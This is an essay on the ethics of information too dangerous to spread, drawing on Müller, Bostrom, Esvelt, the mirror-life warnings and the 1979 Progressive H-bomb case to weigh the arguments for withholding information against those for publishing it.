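# Information too dangerous to spread, and how the Internet changes the risk

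## What sets dangerous information apart from secrets, lies and owned information

Dangerous information is true information whose spread is objectionable because of what people could do with it, not because anyone has a right over it. The standard example is the design of a nuclear weapon. Other examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal virus and, on a smaller scale, the details of a security flaw that a software company has not yet fixed. What to do about such information became an urgent question after physicists built the atomic bomb. People still disagree about whether it is a real category and whether anyone can hold it back now that digital copying is so easy.

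In *Some Information Is too Dangerous to Be on the Internet*, the philosopher Vincent C. Müller (2006) argued that information too dangerous to spread forms a category of its own, which had received too little attention. People already may not freely share or use many other kinds of information, such as medical records, trade secrets, libels and patented designs. Müller sorted these cases first and then asked what they did not cover.

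### Having information and using it

Müller defines information as any content that could become a person's knowledge. It can be information *that* something is so (the bank closes at five) or information *how* to do something (how to bake bread). It need not be in words, since how a thing looks or tastes also counts. Worries about danger mostly concern information *how*, but the line between the two isn't sharp. For example, the fact that a program has a particular flaw can tell a skilled intruder most of how to break in.

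Much of what people do with words falls outside the topic of dangerous information. Someone who gives an order, insults a neighbour or says "I do" at a wedding is performing an act, and the ethical question is about that act. Müller sets such acts aside, along with things people just happen to do by computer, like transferring money or robbing a bank. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a similar exclusion in *Information Hazards* (2011). A dictator who orders an invasion does enormous harm by speaking, but the harm comes from the command, not from any fact the listeners learn.

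Müller also separates *access* from *acquisition*. A person has access to information if they could get it when they wanted to, and acquires it when they take it in and understand it. In his example, a thief who steals a diary gains access to the information in it but acquires that information only by reading it. If the diary is in a script the thief cannot decipher, the thief never had access. Whoever has acquired the information "has" it, whether or not they believe it.

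*Spread* means more people coming to have the information, whether or not anyone intends it. A clerk who leaves a file on a train has spread its contents as soon as another passenger reads it. *Use* means acting on the information, a further step that many people who have it will never take.

The requirement that a person understand information in order to acquire it fits diaries better than software. Someone can download a program that packages a technique, run it, and get the result without knowing how it works. Under a strict reading of Müller's definitions, this person has used the information without acquiring it. Müller clearly regards such programs as a serious part of the problem, so it seems best to read "acquisition" loosely here, as getting the information in a form one can act on.

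### What people already restrict

Müller lists five kinds of information that law or custom already restricts. For four of them the trouble lies in the spread.

Secrets can be private or non-private. A private secret is about the person who has a right to it, such as a patient's diagnosis. A non-private secret is something that a person or organisation wants to keep to itself but that is about nobody in particular, such as a bakery's recipe. In Müller's scheme, nobody owns a non-private secret, and two bakeries may be guarding the same recipe without knowing it. Non-private secrets with market value get extra legal protection as trade secrets. The classified files of states and armies are also non-private secrets.

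Defamation is information that degrades someone and is not verifiably true. Telling a man's employer, with no proof, that he steals from the till would be a case. Lies are wider: content, normally known to be false, that the speaker means to deceive with. Most lies are legal, and Müller notes that people sometimes think a lie permissible or even obligatory. Fraud is the familiar exception, as when a seller misstates the mileage of a used car. Then there is "corrupting" information, which adults keep from certain people because of its presumed effect on their character. A cinema that turns a ten-year-old away from a violent film is acting on this idea. (Whether any corrupting information is also dangerous information is a matter of dispute.)

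With owned information, the problem is unauthorized use. Anyone may read about a patented corkscrew and describe it to their friends, but they need the patent holder's permission to manufacture it for sale. Copyright blurs the distinction between spreading and using a little, since copying out a novel does both. Müller considers the use, rather than the spreading, objectionable.

In most of these cases, someone can allow the information to be shared or used, either because it is about them or because they have the right to control it. Once they consent, nobody else has grounds to complain. The diarist can publish her diary, the bakery can print its recipe on the bag, and the patent holder can sell a licence.

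Müller's list makes the pattern look tidier than it is in some cases. Young children cannot give valid consent, so he treats the state as acting for them. He says much the same about some lies, where the state acts for people or groups whose rights the lie is thought to infringe. One illegal lie he mentions is Holocaust denial in Germany, and it is hard to say who could license that. But one can still identify the people the rule protects and their connection with what is said about them, which is enough for the contrast he wants to draw.

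### Nobody to ask for permission

Nobody's consent can make dangerous information safe to spread. Müller asks the reader to imagine finding a way to kill all life on Earth at a stroke. The method isn't about anybody, and although the discoverer could perhaps claim to own it, their permission wouldn't make it safe to post. Any restriction would therefore have to bind everyone, including the discoverer, whether or not anyone consented to the spread. A reader can accept this distinction without accepting Müller's further argument that, because using the information would be wrong, spreading it is also wrong and should be restricted.

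"Everyone" is slightly too broad, because Müller does not want such knowledge to vanish and thinks society needs a few specialists in poisons and bombs. They would hold it because their work requires it, not because they own it and may share it as they like.

The potential victims have a right not to be killed, but that isn't a right over the information. Since nobody knows beforehand who the victims would be, nobody can ask for their consent.

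The consent test also helps when a case falls under two headings. A weapon design in a government vault is a state secret. Suppose the government declassified it. If the only objection to publishing was that the government wanted to keep the design to itself, that objection would be gone. If people would still have good reason to want the design unpublished, it was dangerous information all along, whether or not it was classified. A software flaw can also fall under two headings. The company may want it kept quiet to protect its reputation, while its customers want it kept quiet, at least until it is fixed, for their own safety.

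Existing law contains something close to a restriction on information that has no owner. A US federal statute makes it a crime to give someone bomb-making information while knowing that this person intends to commit a crime with it. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, reported an appeals ruling that upheld this limit. The judges reasoned that such sharing is in practice a way of aiding the crime, so the First Amendment does not protect it. The offence does not involve anyone's property or privacy, but it depends on what the speaker knows about the recipient, and a companion provision depends on what the speaker intends. Someone who posts the same text for strangers, with no particular intention and no knowledge of who will read it, seems to fall under neither. Müller's category would cover that person too, because it depends on the content and on what people could do with it.

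A related legal idea, crime-facilitating speech, is much broader. Eugene Volokh defines it in his 2005 law-review article *Crime-Facilitating Speech* as any communication whose information makes it easier or safer for some of its audience to commit crimes or certain other harmful acts, whether or not the speaker intends this. His definition covers bomb manuals, a newspaper report that names a witness, a web page that lists other people's credit card numbers, and a driver who flashes his lights to warn others of a speed trap. Some of these are privacy cases in Müller's terms, and warning of a speed trap is hardly dangerous.

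Volokh grouped them on purpose, because if a court allowed a ban on bomb manuals merely because the publisher knows that some readers will misuse them, the same reasoning would reach academic articles on computer security. Anyone who defines dangerous information by generalising from the most frightening example risks including such articles too. However, Volokh was asking what the Constitution lets the state punish. He expressly left aside whether a speaker with a legal right to publish ought to hold back, which is mainly what Müller asks.

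### Bostrom's wider term

Many later writers use Bostrom's vocabulary instead of Müller's. Bostrom defines an *information hazard* as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm. The hazard is the risk, not the harm itself. Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards*, an explanatory post written for a research group, infers from this that a paper about a technology that looks dangerous can be an information hazard even if the technology later proves safe. The post also advises against applying the label to something as broad as all biological research, where nobody has a specific reason to expect harm.

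Bostrom sorts hazards partly by the way in which the information travels, and three of his modes matter most for dangerous information.

A *data hazard* comes from specific details. A blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon is one of his examples.

An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, without a detailed specification. The idea that a bomb could be made using nuclear fission may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Sometimes just learning that something is possible makes others more likely to try it and succeed. This may limit what a policy of withholding details can achieve, since an announcement that leaves out every detail may still reveal the most useful fact, that the project worked.

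An *attention hazard* comes from drawing attention to something that is already public. Bostrom argues that there are countless ways to do harm, and someone who wants to do it has to find out which are worth pursuing. Experts who publicly concentrate on their own side's worst weakness do part of that search for him.

The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* quotes an April 1999 message about biological weapons from Ayman al-Zawahiri, one of the founders of al-Qaeda's weapons programme, to a colleague. He wrote that the group had noticed such weapons only because "the enemy drew our attention to them" by frequently warning how easy they were to make. This is one man's account of his own motives, and George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, instead traced the group's interest to the nerve gas attack that a Japanese cult carried out on the Tokyo subway in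 1995. If Tenet is right, the episode looks more like an idea hazard, since the attack showed that a private group could do such a thing. Under either explanation, the group could have become interested without anyone leaking a secret.

Attempts to suppress information can themselves create an attention hazard. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a book he considered rather dull, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

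Bostrom and Müller are describing different things. Bostrom names more than thirty types of hazard, and many of them have nothing to do with weapons. One is the *spoiler hazard*, which he illustrates with his father, who would avoid the result of a football match he planned to watch later, only for Bostrom's grandfather to give it away with hints. Another is the *embarrassment hazard*. If a rival for a job knows more than you do and gets it, that is a *competitiveness hazard*. Whether something counts as an information hazard can also depend on whose side one takes. A wanted man faces one when the police might learn where he is, although most people would be glad if they did.

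Bostrom's category is broad because he was cataloguing the ways true information can do harm, and he put off the question of how those harms compare with the benefits. He can therefore call something an information hazard without implying that anyone should withhold it, and he thinks that in many cases the best response is to carry on as if the hazard did not exist. Müller's category, by contrast, covers only information that should be withheld.

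Bostrom's term also covers much of what Müller had treated separately as a matter of personal rights. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), a survey of the risks of AI systems that generate text, has a section on information hazards that deals largely with leaks of private data. The section's examples include a revealed trade secret and a health diagnosis that distresses the patient. These are all information hazards by Bostrom's definition, but they are not dangerous information, because in each case someone's right or own wellbeing explains the objection.

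Some people use the term "information hazard" only for information that harms the person who learns it. Convergence Analysis calls this a misuse, since it covers only part of what Bostrom meant. It also leaves out the harm to other people, which matters most here. Someone who doesn't want to know how a novel ends can choose to skip the reviews. A weapon design may do no harm to a willing reader, but it puts other people at risk who will probably never see it.

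### Falsehood and opinion

False information falls outside the subject, which is information that is dangerous because it is true. False information also does a great deal of harm, but it does so by misleading people, and the usual remedy is to supply the truth.

Political opinion, however repellent, is not dangerous information either. Müller thinks al-Qaeda should have the right to a website that defends its views, and that only something like bomb-making guidelines on that site would count as dangerous information. Volokh's analysis helps to explain why the line might fall there. To commit a typical crime, a person must want to do it, know how, and either have some confidence of getting away with it or not care about being caught. Advocacy affects the desire, usually slowly enough that other people have time to argue back. Instructions can supply the knowledge at once, and no counter-argument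 will make a reader forget it. If a pamphlet contains both, Müller's distinction would count only the instructions as dangerous information.

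## The case that some information should not be spread

Müller's argument for restricting dangerous information starts from the claim that some information is always wrong to use. He holds that all such information is wrong to spread for that reason, and that no other information is wrong to spread.

Müller shows that the first class has at least one member, the method for killing all life on Earth at once. Using it would be wrong whatever a person hoped to achieve. In a footnote, he allows that someone could disagree, but only if they valued something above life on Earth that lay beyond the Earth, on another planet or in a place like the Christian heaven.

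The argument then runs like this:

1. Using the information is always wrong, so we want to prevent its use.
2. Nothing speaks in favour of spreading it, except the general principle that information should be free.
3. That principle is the very thing in dispute, so it can't settle the matter.
4. Therefore spreading the information is wrong.

### Where the strict argument fails

Müller's argument leaves out a premise it needs, which is that information becomes more likely to be used as more people have it. People can know how to do something terrible and never do it, so information that is wrong to use isn't necessarily wrong to spread. The missing premise is usually true, but not always. Suppose a method for destroying the Earth required the entire energy output of a star. Using it would always be wrong, yet a physics lecturer could explain it to first-year students without putting anyone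 in danger.

The second premise is too strong as well. Understanding an attack sometimes lets people detect it or protect others from it, which is a reason to tell them about it. Müller accepts this when he says that society needs specialists in poisons and bombs. So he needs the narrower claim that there is no good reason to tell *everybody*.

The first premise has the most serious problem, which Müller himself points out. When he moves from his imaginary method to real bombs and poisons, he finds that he cannot say using them is always wrong. If poisoning Hitler had been the only way to remove him from power, and would have saved many innocent lives, there might have been a duty to do it. The security expert Bruce Schneier had written that he could live with tools that have both good and bad uses but disliked tools that have only bad ones. Müller finds this plausible, but adds that "it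 requires little imagination to find good use for almost anything".

This concession leaves little in the strict category beyond the method for killing all life and perhaps a few things like it. The design of a nuclear weapon probably doesn't belong there, since many people think it is acceptable for a state to build such weapons to deter an attack.

Müller replies that justified uses of such techniques are so rare that we must restrict their spread anyway. His real example is a pair of articles on sabotaging railway lines, from the outlawed German periodical *Radikal*. But he can no longer argue, as he did at first, that spreading the information is wrong because using it is always wrong. He now has to weigh the bad uses against the good ones.

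The argument for restricting some information is stronger if it starts from how much harm one misuse could do and how likely someone is to try it, rather than from how rare the justified uses are. A trick for getting free drinks out of a vending machine has hardly any justified uses, but it would be odd to build a system of restrictions around it, because the harm is so small. Nearly everyone who looks up the genetic sequence of a lethal virus may be working on a vaccine or a diagnostic test, but a single misuse could kill an enormous number of people.

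### The chance that at least one person misuses it

Suppose that *n* people have a piece of information, and that each of them has a probability *p* of misusing it. The chance that one particular person does not misuse it is 1 − p. If the holders act independently, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one of them does is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If *p*, the chance that any one holder misuses the information, is one in a million, the holders are very trustworthy by most standards. With 100 holders, the chance of at least one misuse is about 0.01%. With a million, it is about 63%, even though the people in the larger group are no less trustworthy. The Internet makes it easy to go from 100 holders to a million.

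| People who have the information | Chance of at least one misuse if p is one in a million | Chance if p is one in a hundred million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 5,000,000 | 99% | 5% |

The last column is there because nobody knows what *p* is. It depends on whether someone who has the information wants to do the harm, can get the materials, has the skill and avoids being caught first. For a software flaw that a downloaded program exploits automatically, *p* might be far higher than one in a million. For a nuclear weapon, it might be practically zero for anyone without a state behind them. The formula doesn't supply a value for *p*, and someone who thinks a lack of written instructions rarely holds attackers back will put in a smaller number.

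The formula also assumes that each holder's chance of success is independent, and it overstates the risk when those chances depend on a shared factor, such as whether the method works. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a published method doesn't work at all, and that otherwise each holder has a two-in-a-million chance of misusing it successfully. The average risk per person is still one in a million. But with a million holders, the chance of at least one successful misuse is about 43%, not 63%, because if the method doesn't work, every holder fails.

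Assuming that everyone has the same *p* can also understate the risk. People who look for a weapon design are more likely than the general public to want a weapon, so an estimate of *p* based on the general public would be too low. The formula can still support sharing with vetted experts, because vetting keeps both *n* and *p* down.

How much this matters depends on how much harm a single misuse can do. If each misuse does limited damage, such as derailing one train, the expected number of misuses matters most, and the total damage can be weighed against the information's benefits. But if a single misuse could kill millions of people, there may be no chance to apply the lessons from it. A 1% chance of such a misuse would then be a strong reason not to publish, even if almost every reader had good intentions.

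### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (a mix of good and bad). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes more to luck than to careful policy.

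Bostrom's best-known illustration is "easy nukes". Building a nuclear weapon turned out to require rare materials and a large industrial effort, but nobody could have been sure of that before physicists did the work. He asks what would have happened if ordinary people could have released the same energy at home with common materials. Even if nearly everyone had refrained, a few people would not have, and cities would probably not have survived. In the formula, *p* would still be small, but *n* would be most of the adult population.

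Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves the *semi-anarchic default condition*. In this condition, states have a limited capacity to stop people before they act, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that some would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts for over a decade.

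Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

The thought experiment is useful to Müller because, unlike in the real cases, getting the instructions would be the only barrier in a world with easy nukes. Restricting them would plainly be justified there if it could work. But Bostrom doubts that holding back technology would be enough in general, and much of his paper is about far more intrusive measures, including preventive policing with near-total surveillance. He acknowledges that such powers could also lead to disaster, such as a lasting tyranny. Someone who accepts the hypothesis might still conclude that withholding information is a weak defence, or that it is attractive because the other defences are so unpleasant.

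### The unilateralist's curse

The dangers discussed so far come from readers who misuse information. The decision to publish is another source of danger, even if everyone involved means well.

Suppose ten scientists independently discover the same hazardous result, and publishing it would be a mistake. Each thinks conscientiously about whether to publish and has only a 5% chance of deciding wrongly. The chance that all ten decide correctly is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. That leaves about a 40% chance that at least one of them publishes, after which the restraint of the others makes little difference.

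Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem *the unilateralist's curse* in a 2016 paper of that name. In one of their examples, researchers working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a form of the virus that spreads through the air. Most of them think publishing would be too risky. One disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. The person who goes ahead is likely to be the one who most overestimates the benefits, much as the winner of an auction is likely to be the bidder who most overestimates the item's value.

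Their remedy is for each member of the group to give weight to the others' judgement instead of acting on their own estimate alone. If publication needed the agreement of two of the ten scientists, the chance of a mistake would fall from 40% to about 9%. If it needed a majority, the chance would fall to about three in a million. These figures assume that the scientists err independently, but people who trained together and read the same journals probably don't. They also assume that the scientists know of one another, but rivals who keep their work secret often won't.

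The curse can also lead to too much caution. If any one of ten reviewers can block a paper, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, then about 40% of harmless papers get blocked. But publication is very hard to undo, whereas a group that wrongly waits can publish next year, although people may suffer in the meantime without the information.

### Esvelt's case for caution in biology

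The biologist Kevin Esvelt (2018) applied much of this to his own field in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*. He was responding to a controversy over a research team that had assembled the horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, from commercially bought DNA fragments and published its method. Nobody disputes that the work was physically harmless. Esvelt left open whether its benefits justified the risk of publishing it.

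He objected to what the publication drew attention to. Specialists in synthetic biology already knew that someone could build a virus of this kind, because other teams had assembled much larger genomes. But few people outside the field would have connected synthetic yeast chromosomes with deadly viruses. News reports on horsepox made that connection and explained its implications. Much of this was what Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

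Esvelt thought the team could have achieved the same benefits more safely. It could have published evidence that horsepox might work as a vaccine without mentioning where the virus came from. To advance the assembly technique, researchers could have used a virus of similar size with no especially deadly relative. He argued that nobody suggested this in time because scientists keep their plans to themselves for fear that a rival will do the work first, so experts discuss the danger only after the results are out. He proposed that scientists in a few risky fields submit their plans to other experts before doing the experiments, and do so confidentially where the plan itself would be hazardous.

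This is close to the remedy for the unilateralist's curse, and Esvelt gives a similar reason for it, that "just one well-meaning scientist" is enough to release a technological hazard irretrievably. But he supported openness in some cases. He had earlier helped to publish the idea of a CRISPR-based gene drive, which spreads an engineered change through a wild population. He and his colleagues first consulted experts from several fields, who agreed that the technique would be hard to misuse because it spreads slowly over generations, is easy to detect and can be overwritten by another gene drive. They also thought that people deserved a say in changes to ecosystems they share.

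Esvelt wrote that anyone with an Internet connection can find the genetic blueprints of viruses that might kill millions of people, and that certain encyclopedia articles point to the relevant literature. Academics normally cite sources for such claims, but Esvelt followed his own advice and told his readers that he had deliberately left them out. He argued that each additional citation of a public hazard may seem almost harmless, but that together they make the dangerous details easy for everyone to find. Twelve years earlier, Müller had similarly noted that many websites violated his principles and that he could not name them without contradicting himself.

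The drawback of this caution is that readers can't check Esvelt's claim. He didn't apply the rule to everything, since his paper cites the horsepox study, which had already been in the news. This exception may well be right, because another citation of a famous paper would hardly help an attacker, whereas a list of obscure papers would save them a lot of searching.

Much of the paper concerns measures other than withholding information. Esvelt wanted every company that sells synthetic DNA to screen its orders for hazardous sequences, and thought this could remove the most serious foreseeable biological threats posed by people without state backing. If he is right, controlling materials can sometimes do more than controlling what people read.

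### Mirror life

Müller's way to kill all life on Earth was a thought experiment. Its closest real-world counterpart is probably *mirror life*, a hypothetical form of life that scientists publicly warned against in December 2024.

Many of the molecules in living things come in two versions that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. In all known life, DNA is right-handed and the amino acids in proteins are left-handed. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite versions. It could not evolve from existing life, because its molecules would all have to reverse at once, but scientists might one day build one.

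In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in natural bacteria. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so mirror bacteria would probably evade many of the defences of people, animals and plants. The viruses that kill bacteria could not infect them, and many other predators might fail to kill them too. They could not rule out a scenario in which mirror bacteria spread through many ecosystems and caused lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

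The 38 authors included Nobel Prize winners and several researchers who had hoped to create mirror life. Most began as sceptics. Their evidence is indirect, since there is no mirror bacterium to study. It includes experiments in which mirror proteins did not reliably trigger normal immune responses. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, co-author James Smith also pointed to patients with inherited immune disorders, in whom the failure of a single part of the immune system can be fatal in childhood. This evidence makes the danger plausible but does not show how far mirror bacteria would spread. Smith thought that humanity could probably protect at least small populations and enough food for them, so even the worst case he described is less severe than Müller's.

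Mirror life fits the rebuilt argument well. The possible harm is enormous and probably irreversible. A living mirror organism would have few good uses, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules, such as long-lasting drugs, without one. Safeguards in one laboratory would not solve the problem. Adamala and colleagues argued that once a safely contained mirror bacterium existed, others could copy the methods and leave the safeguards out. They recommended against permitting or funding research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, but recommended that work on mirror molecules for medicine continue.

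However, the dangerous details don't exist yet. The paper asked people not to *produce* certain knowledge, whereas Müller was mostly concerned with knowledge that somebody already has. Smith's reason for acting this early was that scientists who pause can start again if the danger turns out to be exaggerated, but if they do the work and the danger turns out to be real, they can't undo what everyone has learned.

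#### Why the authors published

A warning about mirror life also tells people there may be a new way to cause a catastrophe. Smith said the group had thought hard about this. He was persuaded to support the warning because scientists were on course to make mirror life anyway. Well-meaning researchers had treated it as a long-term goal, and without a warning they would have kept developing the technology until they either succeeded or noticed the danger with much less time to respond.

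The early date also limited what a malicious reader could do with the warning. In an interview published by Stanford University (2024), Drew Endy, another author, estimated that an attempt would cost about $500 million. His co-author Mark Davis said that scientists didn't yet have the knowledge but might in 10 or 20 years. Very few people who want to cause mass death have that much money and a large team of skilled biologists. Many funders and scientists could have helped create mirror life by accident, and they most needed to hear the warning.

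This is a problem for Müller's second premise. Even in the case most like his own example, there was a good reason to spread some of the information, apart from a general love of openness. The general idea that mirror bacteria could be catastrophic was an idea hazard, but spreading it probably made the world safer. Working instructions for making the bacteria would be a data hazard, and the same authors would presumably be appalled to see them published.

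#### What followed the warning

The warning seems to have changed the minds of its main audience. Smith said that all the scientists who had said they wanted to make mirror life were now calling for nobody to make it. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reported in July 2026 that no research group was known to be working on mirror organisms, though the EU, the US and China had all funded such projects, some as recently as 2019. If the warning interested malicious readers, that would be much harder to see and might not matter for many years. Smith now worries mostly about such people and about AI speeding up the work.

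Official bodies took up the issue in 2026. In February, WHO (2026) raised the possibility of misuse in a question-and-answer paper, noting that research meant to produce beneficial enzymes could also help someone develop mirror pathogens. In March, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called for governments to agree on "red lines" well before anyone could build a mirror organism. The board expected building one to take at least a decade, but warned that progress could lower the cost and allow a wider range of people to try. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) urged the United States to start early on slow measures such as legislation and treaties.

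The main disagreement now is about where research towards mirror life should stop. The hardest case is a mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that cells use to make proteins. It could not reproduce itself and would be harmless on its own, and some researchers want one for making medicines. But nobody knows how much closer it would bring them to making a living mirror cell. Smith favours leaving a wide margin because of what happened with the editing of human embryos, where the norm allowed scientists to do everything short of what was forbidden, and someone then did what was forbidden.

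Some researchers have also worked on defence. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) described a November proposal to detect mirror organisms by adding fluorescent probes to a sample and measuring how the light from it twists. The researchers had not yet run any tests, but they could try the probes on ordinary cells without making anything dangerous. Adamala and colleagues had recommended this kind of research, but they put prevention first because they did not expect countermeasures to prevent widespread harm.

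### Readers who put freedom of information first

Just after his main argument, Müller says that he has no argument to offer, "at this point", to anyone who holds freedom of information above the other values that using the information might violate. The rebuilt argument won't persuade such a reader either. It depends on comparing the likely harm with the value of letting the information spread, and someone who puts that freedom above everything else will not accept the comparison, however large the harm.

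Müller suggests that familiar restrictions give some reason to doubt that information should always be free. Someone who thinks a hospital should keep its patients' records confidential already accepts an exception. But that restriction protects the patients' own rights over the information, so a person could consistently accept it and still reject any restriction based on danger alone.

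## The case for publishing

Most people who argue for publishing weigh the harms against the benefits rather than putting freedom of information above everything else. They think people underestimate the harm secrecy does and usually overestimate the harm publishing does.

Müller introduces the case for publishing with a remark by Edward Teller, the physicist who did most to promote the American hydrogen bomb. Teller said that "There is no case where ignorance should be preferred to knowledge", and added that this was especially true of terrible knowledge. Müller sides instead with Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. In Müller's account, Oppenheimer wanted to limit the spread of information about nuclear weapons as much as possible, even though it was too late to contain it completely.

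Neither man fits his role very well. Müller implies that Teller's remark dates from soon after the atomic bomb, but WIST (2021), a website that collects quotations, traces it to a 1994 interview in which Teller recalled the debate over whether the United States should develop the hydrogen bomb. A person can want their own government to know something without wanting it published. Oppenheimer spoke warmly of openness. Satyanarayana (2011), in *Dual dual-use research of concern*, quotes him as saying that secrecy "strikes at the very root of what science is".

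Teller's claim is hard to defend if taken literally. The biologists who gave up their plans to build mirror life chose to remain ignorant of how to do it, and that was probably wise. A more defensible version is that an existing danger is usually worse when only a few people understand it than when many do.

### Defenders need the information too

People who know how an attack works can look for ways to stop it. Müller agrees, but he wants only specialists to know. Supporters of publishing reply that nobody can list all the useful specialists in advance. The idea for a better vaccine may come from a laboratory that nobody thought to consult.

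After the anthrax attacks of 2001, critics wanted biology journals to cut the methods sections from worrying papers. Editors of several leading journals answered in a joint statement that a paper has to contain enough detail for other scientists to repeat the work. But they accepted that an editor should change or refuse a paper whose potential harm outweighs its benefits.

In practice, journals hardly ever refused to publish papers because of the risk of misuse. Satyanarayana, a journal editor, reports that the *Nature* group received about 74,000 biology papers between 2004 and 2008 and found only 28 that raised concerns about misuse. No journal had yet rejected a paper on those grounds. When researchers reconstructed the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic, a US advisory board unanimously recommended publication. The editor of *Science* said he would have published the paper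 even if the board had objected.

Satyanarayana takes the small number of rejections as a sign that the problem is not serious. But it could also reflect who made the decisions. Critics pointed out that scientists and editors have an interest in publishing and often know little about security. We also can't tell from the number of rejections whether the published details helped many defenders who could not have got them by asking. Such help is more likely when the defenders are a large and scattered group, like the users of a computer program, than when they work in a few dozen laboratories.

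### United States v. The Progressive

The best-known attempt to stop a magazine from publishing dangerous information began in February 1979. The managing editor of *The Progressive*, a political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, sent the US Department of Energy an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works and asked whether it was technically accurate. The magazine had commissioned the article from a freelance writer, Howard Morland, who said he had used only unclassified sources.

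Officials told the magazine that a significant portion of the article was "restricted data" under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. They did not object to the rest and offered to help rewrite the secret parts. The magazine refused, and on 8 March the government sued.

The Act covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, unless the government has declassified it. The press lawyer James Goodale (1979), in *'Born Classified'*, explained that this was unusual because the government did not have to show that anyone had leaked or stolen the information, or even that an official had ever classified it. In principle, a private citizen could come up with a state secret independently.

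The government argued that harmless-looking public facts can become dangerous when someone puts them together. Hans Bethe, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist who had worked on the bomb, swore that the design concepts in the article did not appear in the public literature. The magazine answered that any diligent person could find them.

Judge Robert Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, mostly agreed with the government. He accepted that some of the material was public, but found the article more accurate and complete than anything in print. He did not think it would let a reader make a weapon, writing that "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," but he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid approaches that don't work. Only five countries had the hydrogen bomb at the time, about 26 years after the first American test, and Warren thought that even delaying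 another country's bomb could matter a great deal.

Warren gave most weight to what he called the "disparity of risk". A later court could correct the mistake if he wrongly silenced the magazine, but wrongly letting it publish might lead to a nuclear war, which nobody could undo. The same asymmetry makes waiting look attractive to scientists who disagree about a hazardous result. Warren first offered the two sides a panel of mediators, as the Federation of American Scientists had suggested. They did not agree to it, and on 26 March he issued the injunction. As far as he knew, no American court had restrained a publication in this way before.

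#### How the injunction collapsed

The information started to come out elsewhere almost at once. Joe Manning, a reporter for the *Milwaukee Sentinel*, spent a week in public libraries and then published his own article on thermonuclear weapons. Erwin Knoll, the editor of *The Progressive*, said in a talk recorded by Minnesota's public radio network (MPR, 1979) that the court order barred him from even saying whether Manning's article was accurate.

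Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote a letter to a senator naming published sources that revealed the secret. According to *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*, an entry in MTSU's encyclopedia of free-speech law, the Department of Energy classified the letter, but seven newspapers printed it anyway. Then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer with an interest in nuclear weapons, described the secret in a letter to another senator. On 15 September, the government went to court to stop a student newspaper in Berkeley from printing Hansen's letter. The next day, a newspaper in Madison printed it in full.

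The Justice Department gave up a day later. The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles* quoted Knoll's estimate that the case had cost his magazine $150,000. The appeals court lifted the injunction on 28 September, and Morland's article appeared in the November issue.

#### What each side takes from the case

In the same issue, Knoll wrote in *Wrestling with Leviathan* that there had never been a secret to protect. The government had identified three secret concepts in the article, but it eventually admitted that two were already public and said that Morland had got the third wrong. It also admitted that it had mistakenly declassified scores of equally sensitive documents and put them on library shelves. WWU's *Does Censorship Make Us Safer?*, a letter to the editor, adds that there is no evidence that anyone built a bomb because of *The Progressive*.

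People who favour restriction can reply that a country that had saved a year of work would be unlikely to announce it. They can also point to Warren's view that a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and a team of gifted scientists. If he was right, publication may have done little harm because so few readers could use the article, but that protection would not apply to a weapon that one person could make. The magazine did not win the argument in court either, because the government dropped the case before the appeals judges ruled on the main question. MTSU's entry describes Warren's opinion as a precedent that judges can still draw on.

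The case is better evidence about when an injunction can work than about whether the information was dangerous. By 1979, too many people knew too much of the secret for an injunction against one magazine to contain it, whether or not the information was harmful.

### Who decides what stays secret

Knoll's deeper objection was to the power secrecy gave officials. The magazine's lawyers needed government clearance to read parts of the case against their clients, and the court forbade them to tell those clients what they read. When the magazine asked Warren in June to lift the injunction, he replied in a secret opinion that the defendants were not allowed to see. Knoll feared that a government with such powers could also suppress the details of the next nuclear accident.

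Secrecy can hide things that voters need to know. According to an article on the Federation of American Scientists website, in nuclear policy "the more important the issue, the greater the secrecy". One of its examples is the heavy water used to make plutonium for India's first atomic bomb. The public learned about this only after two years, and only because Congress insisted. Congress then passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978.

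Warren replied that people can debate nuclear policy without knowing how to build a hydrogen bomb, and he seems right. The heavy-water example supports him, because Congress needed to know what had happened but didn't need a weapon design. Under Müller's definition, a fact that only embarrasses a government isn't dangerous information.

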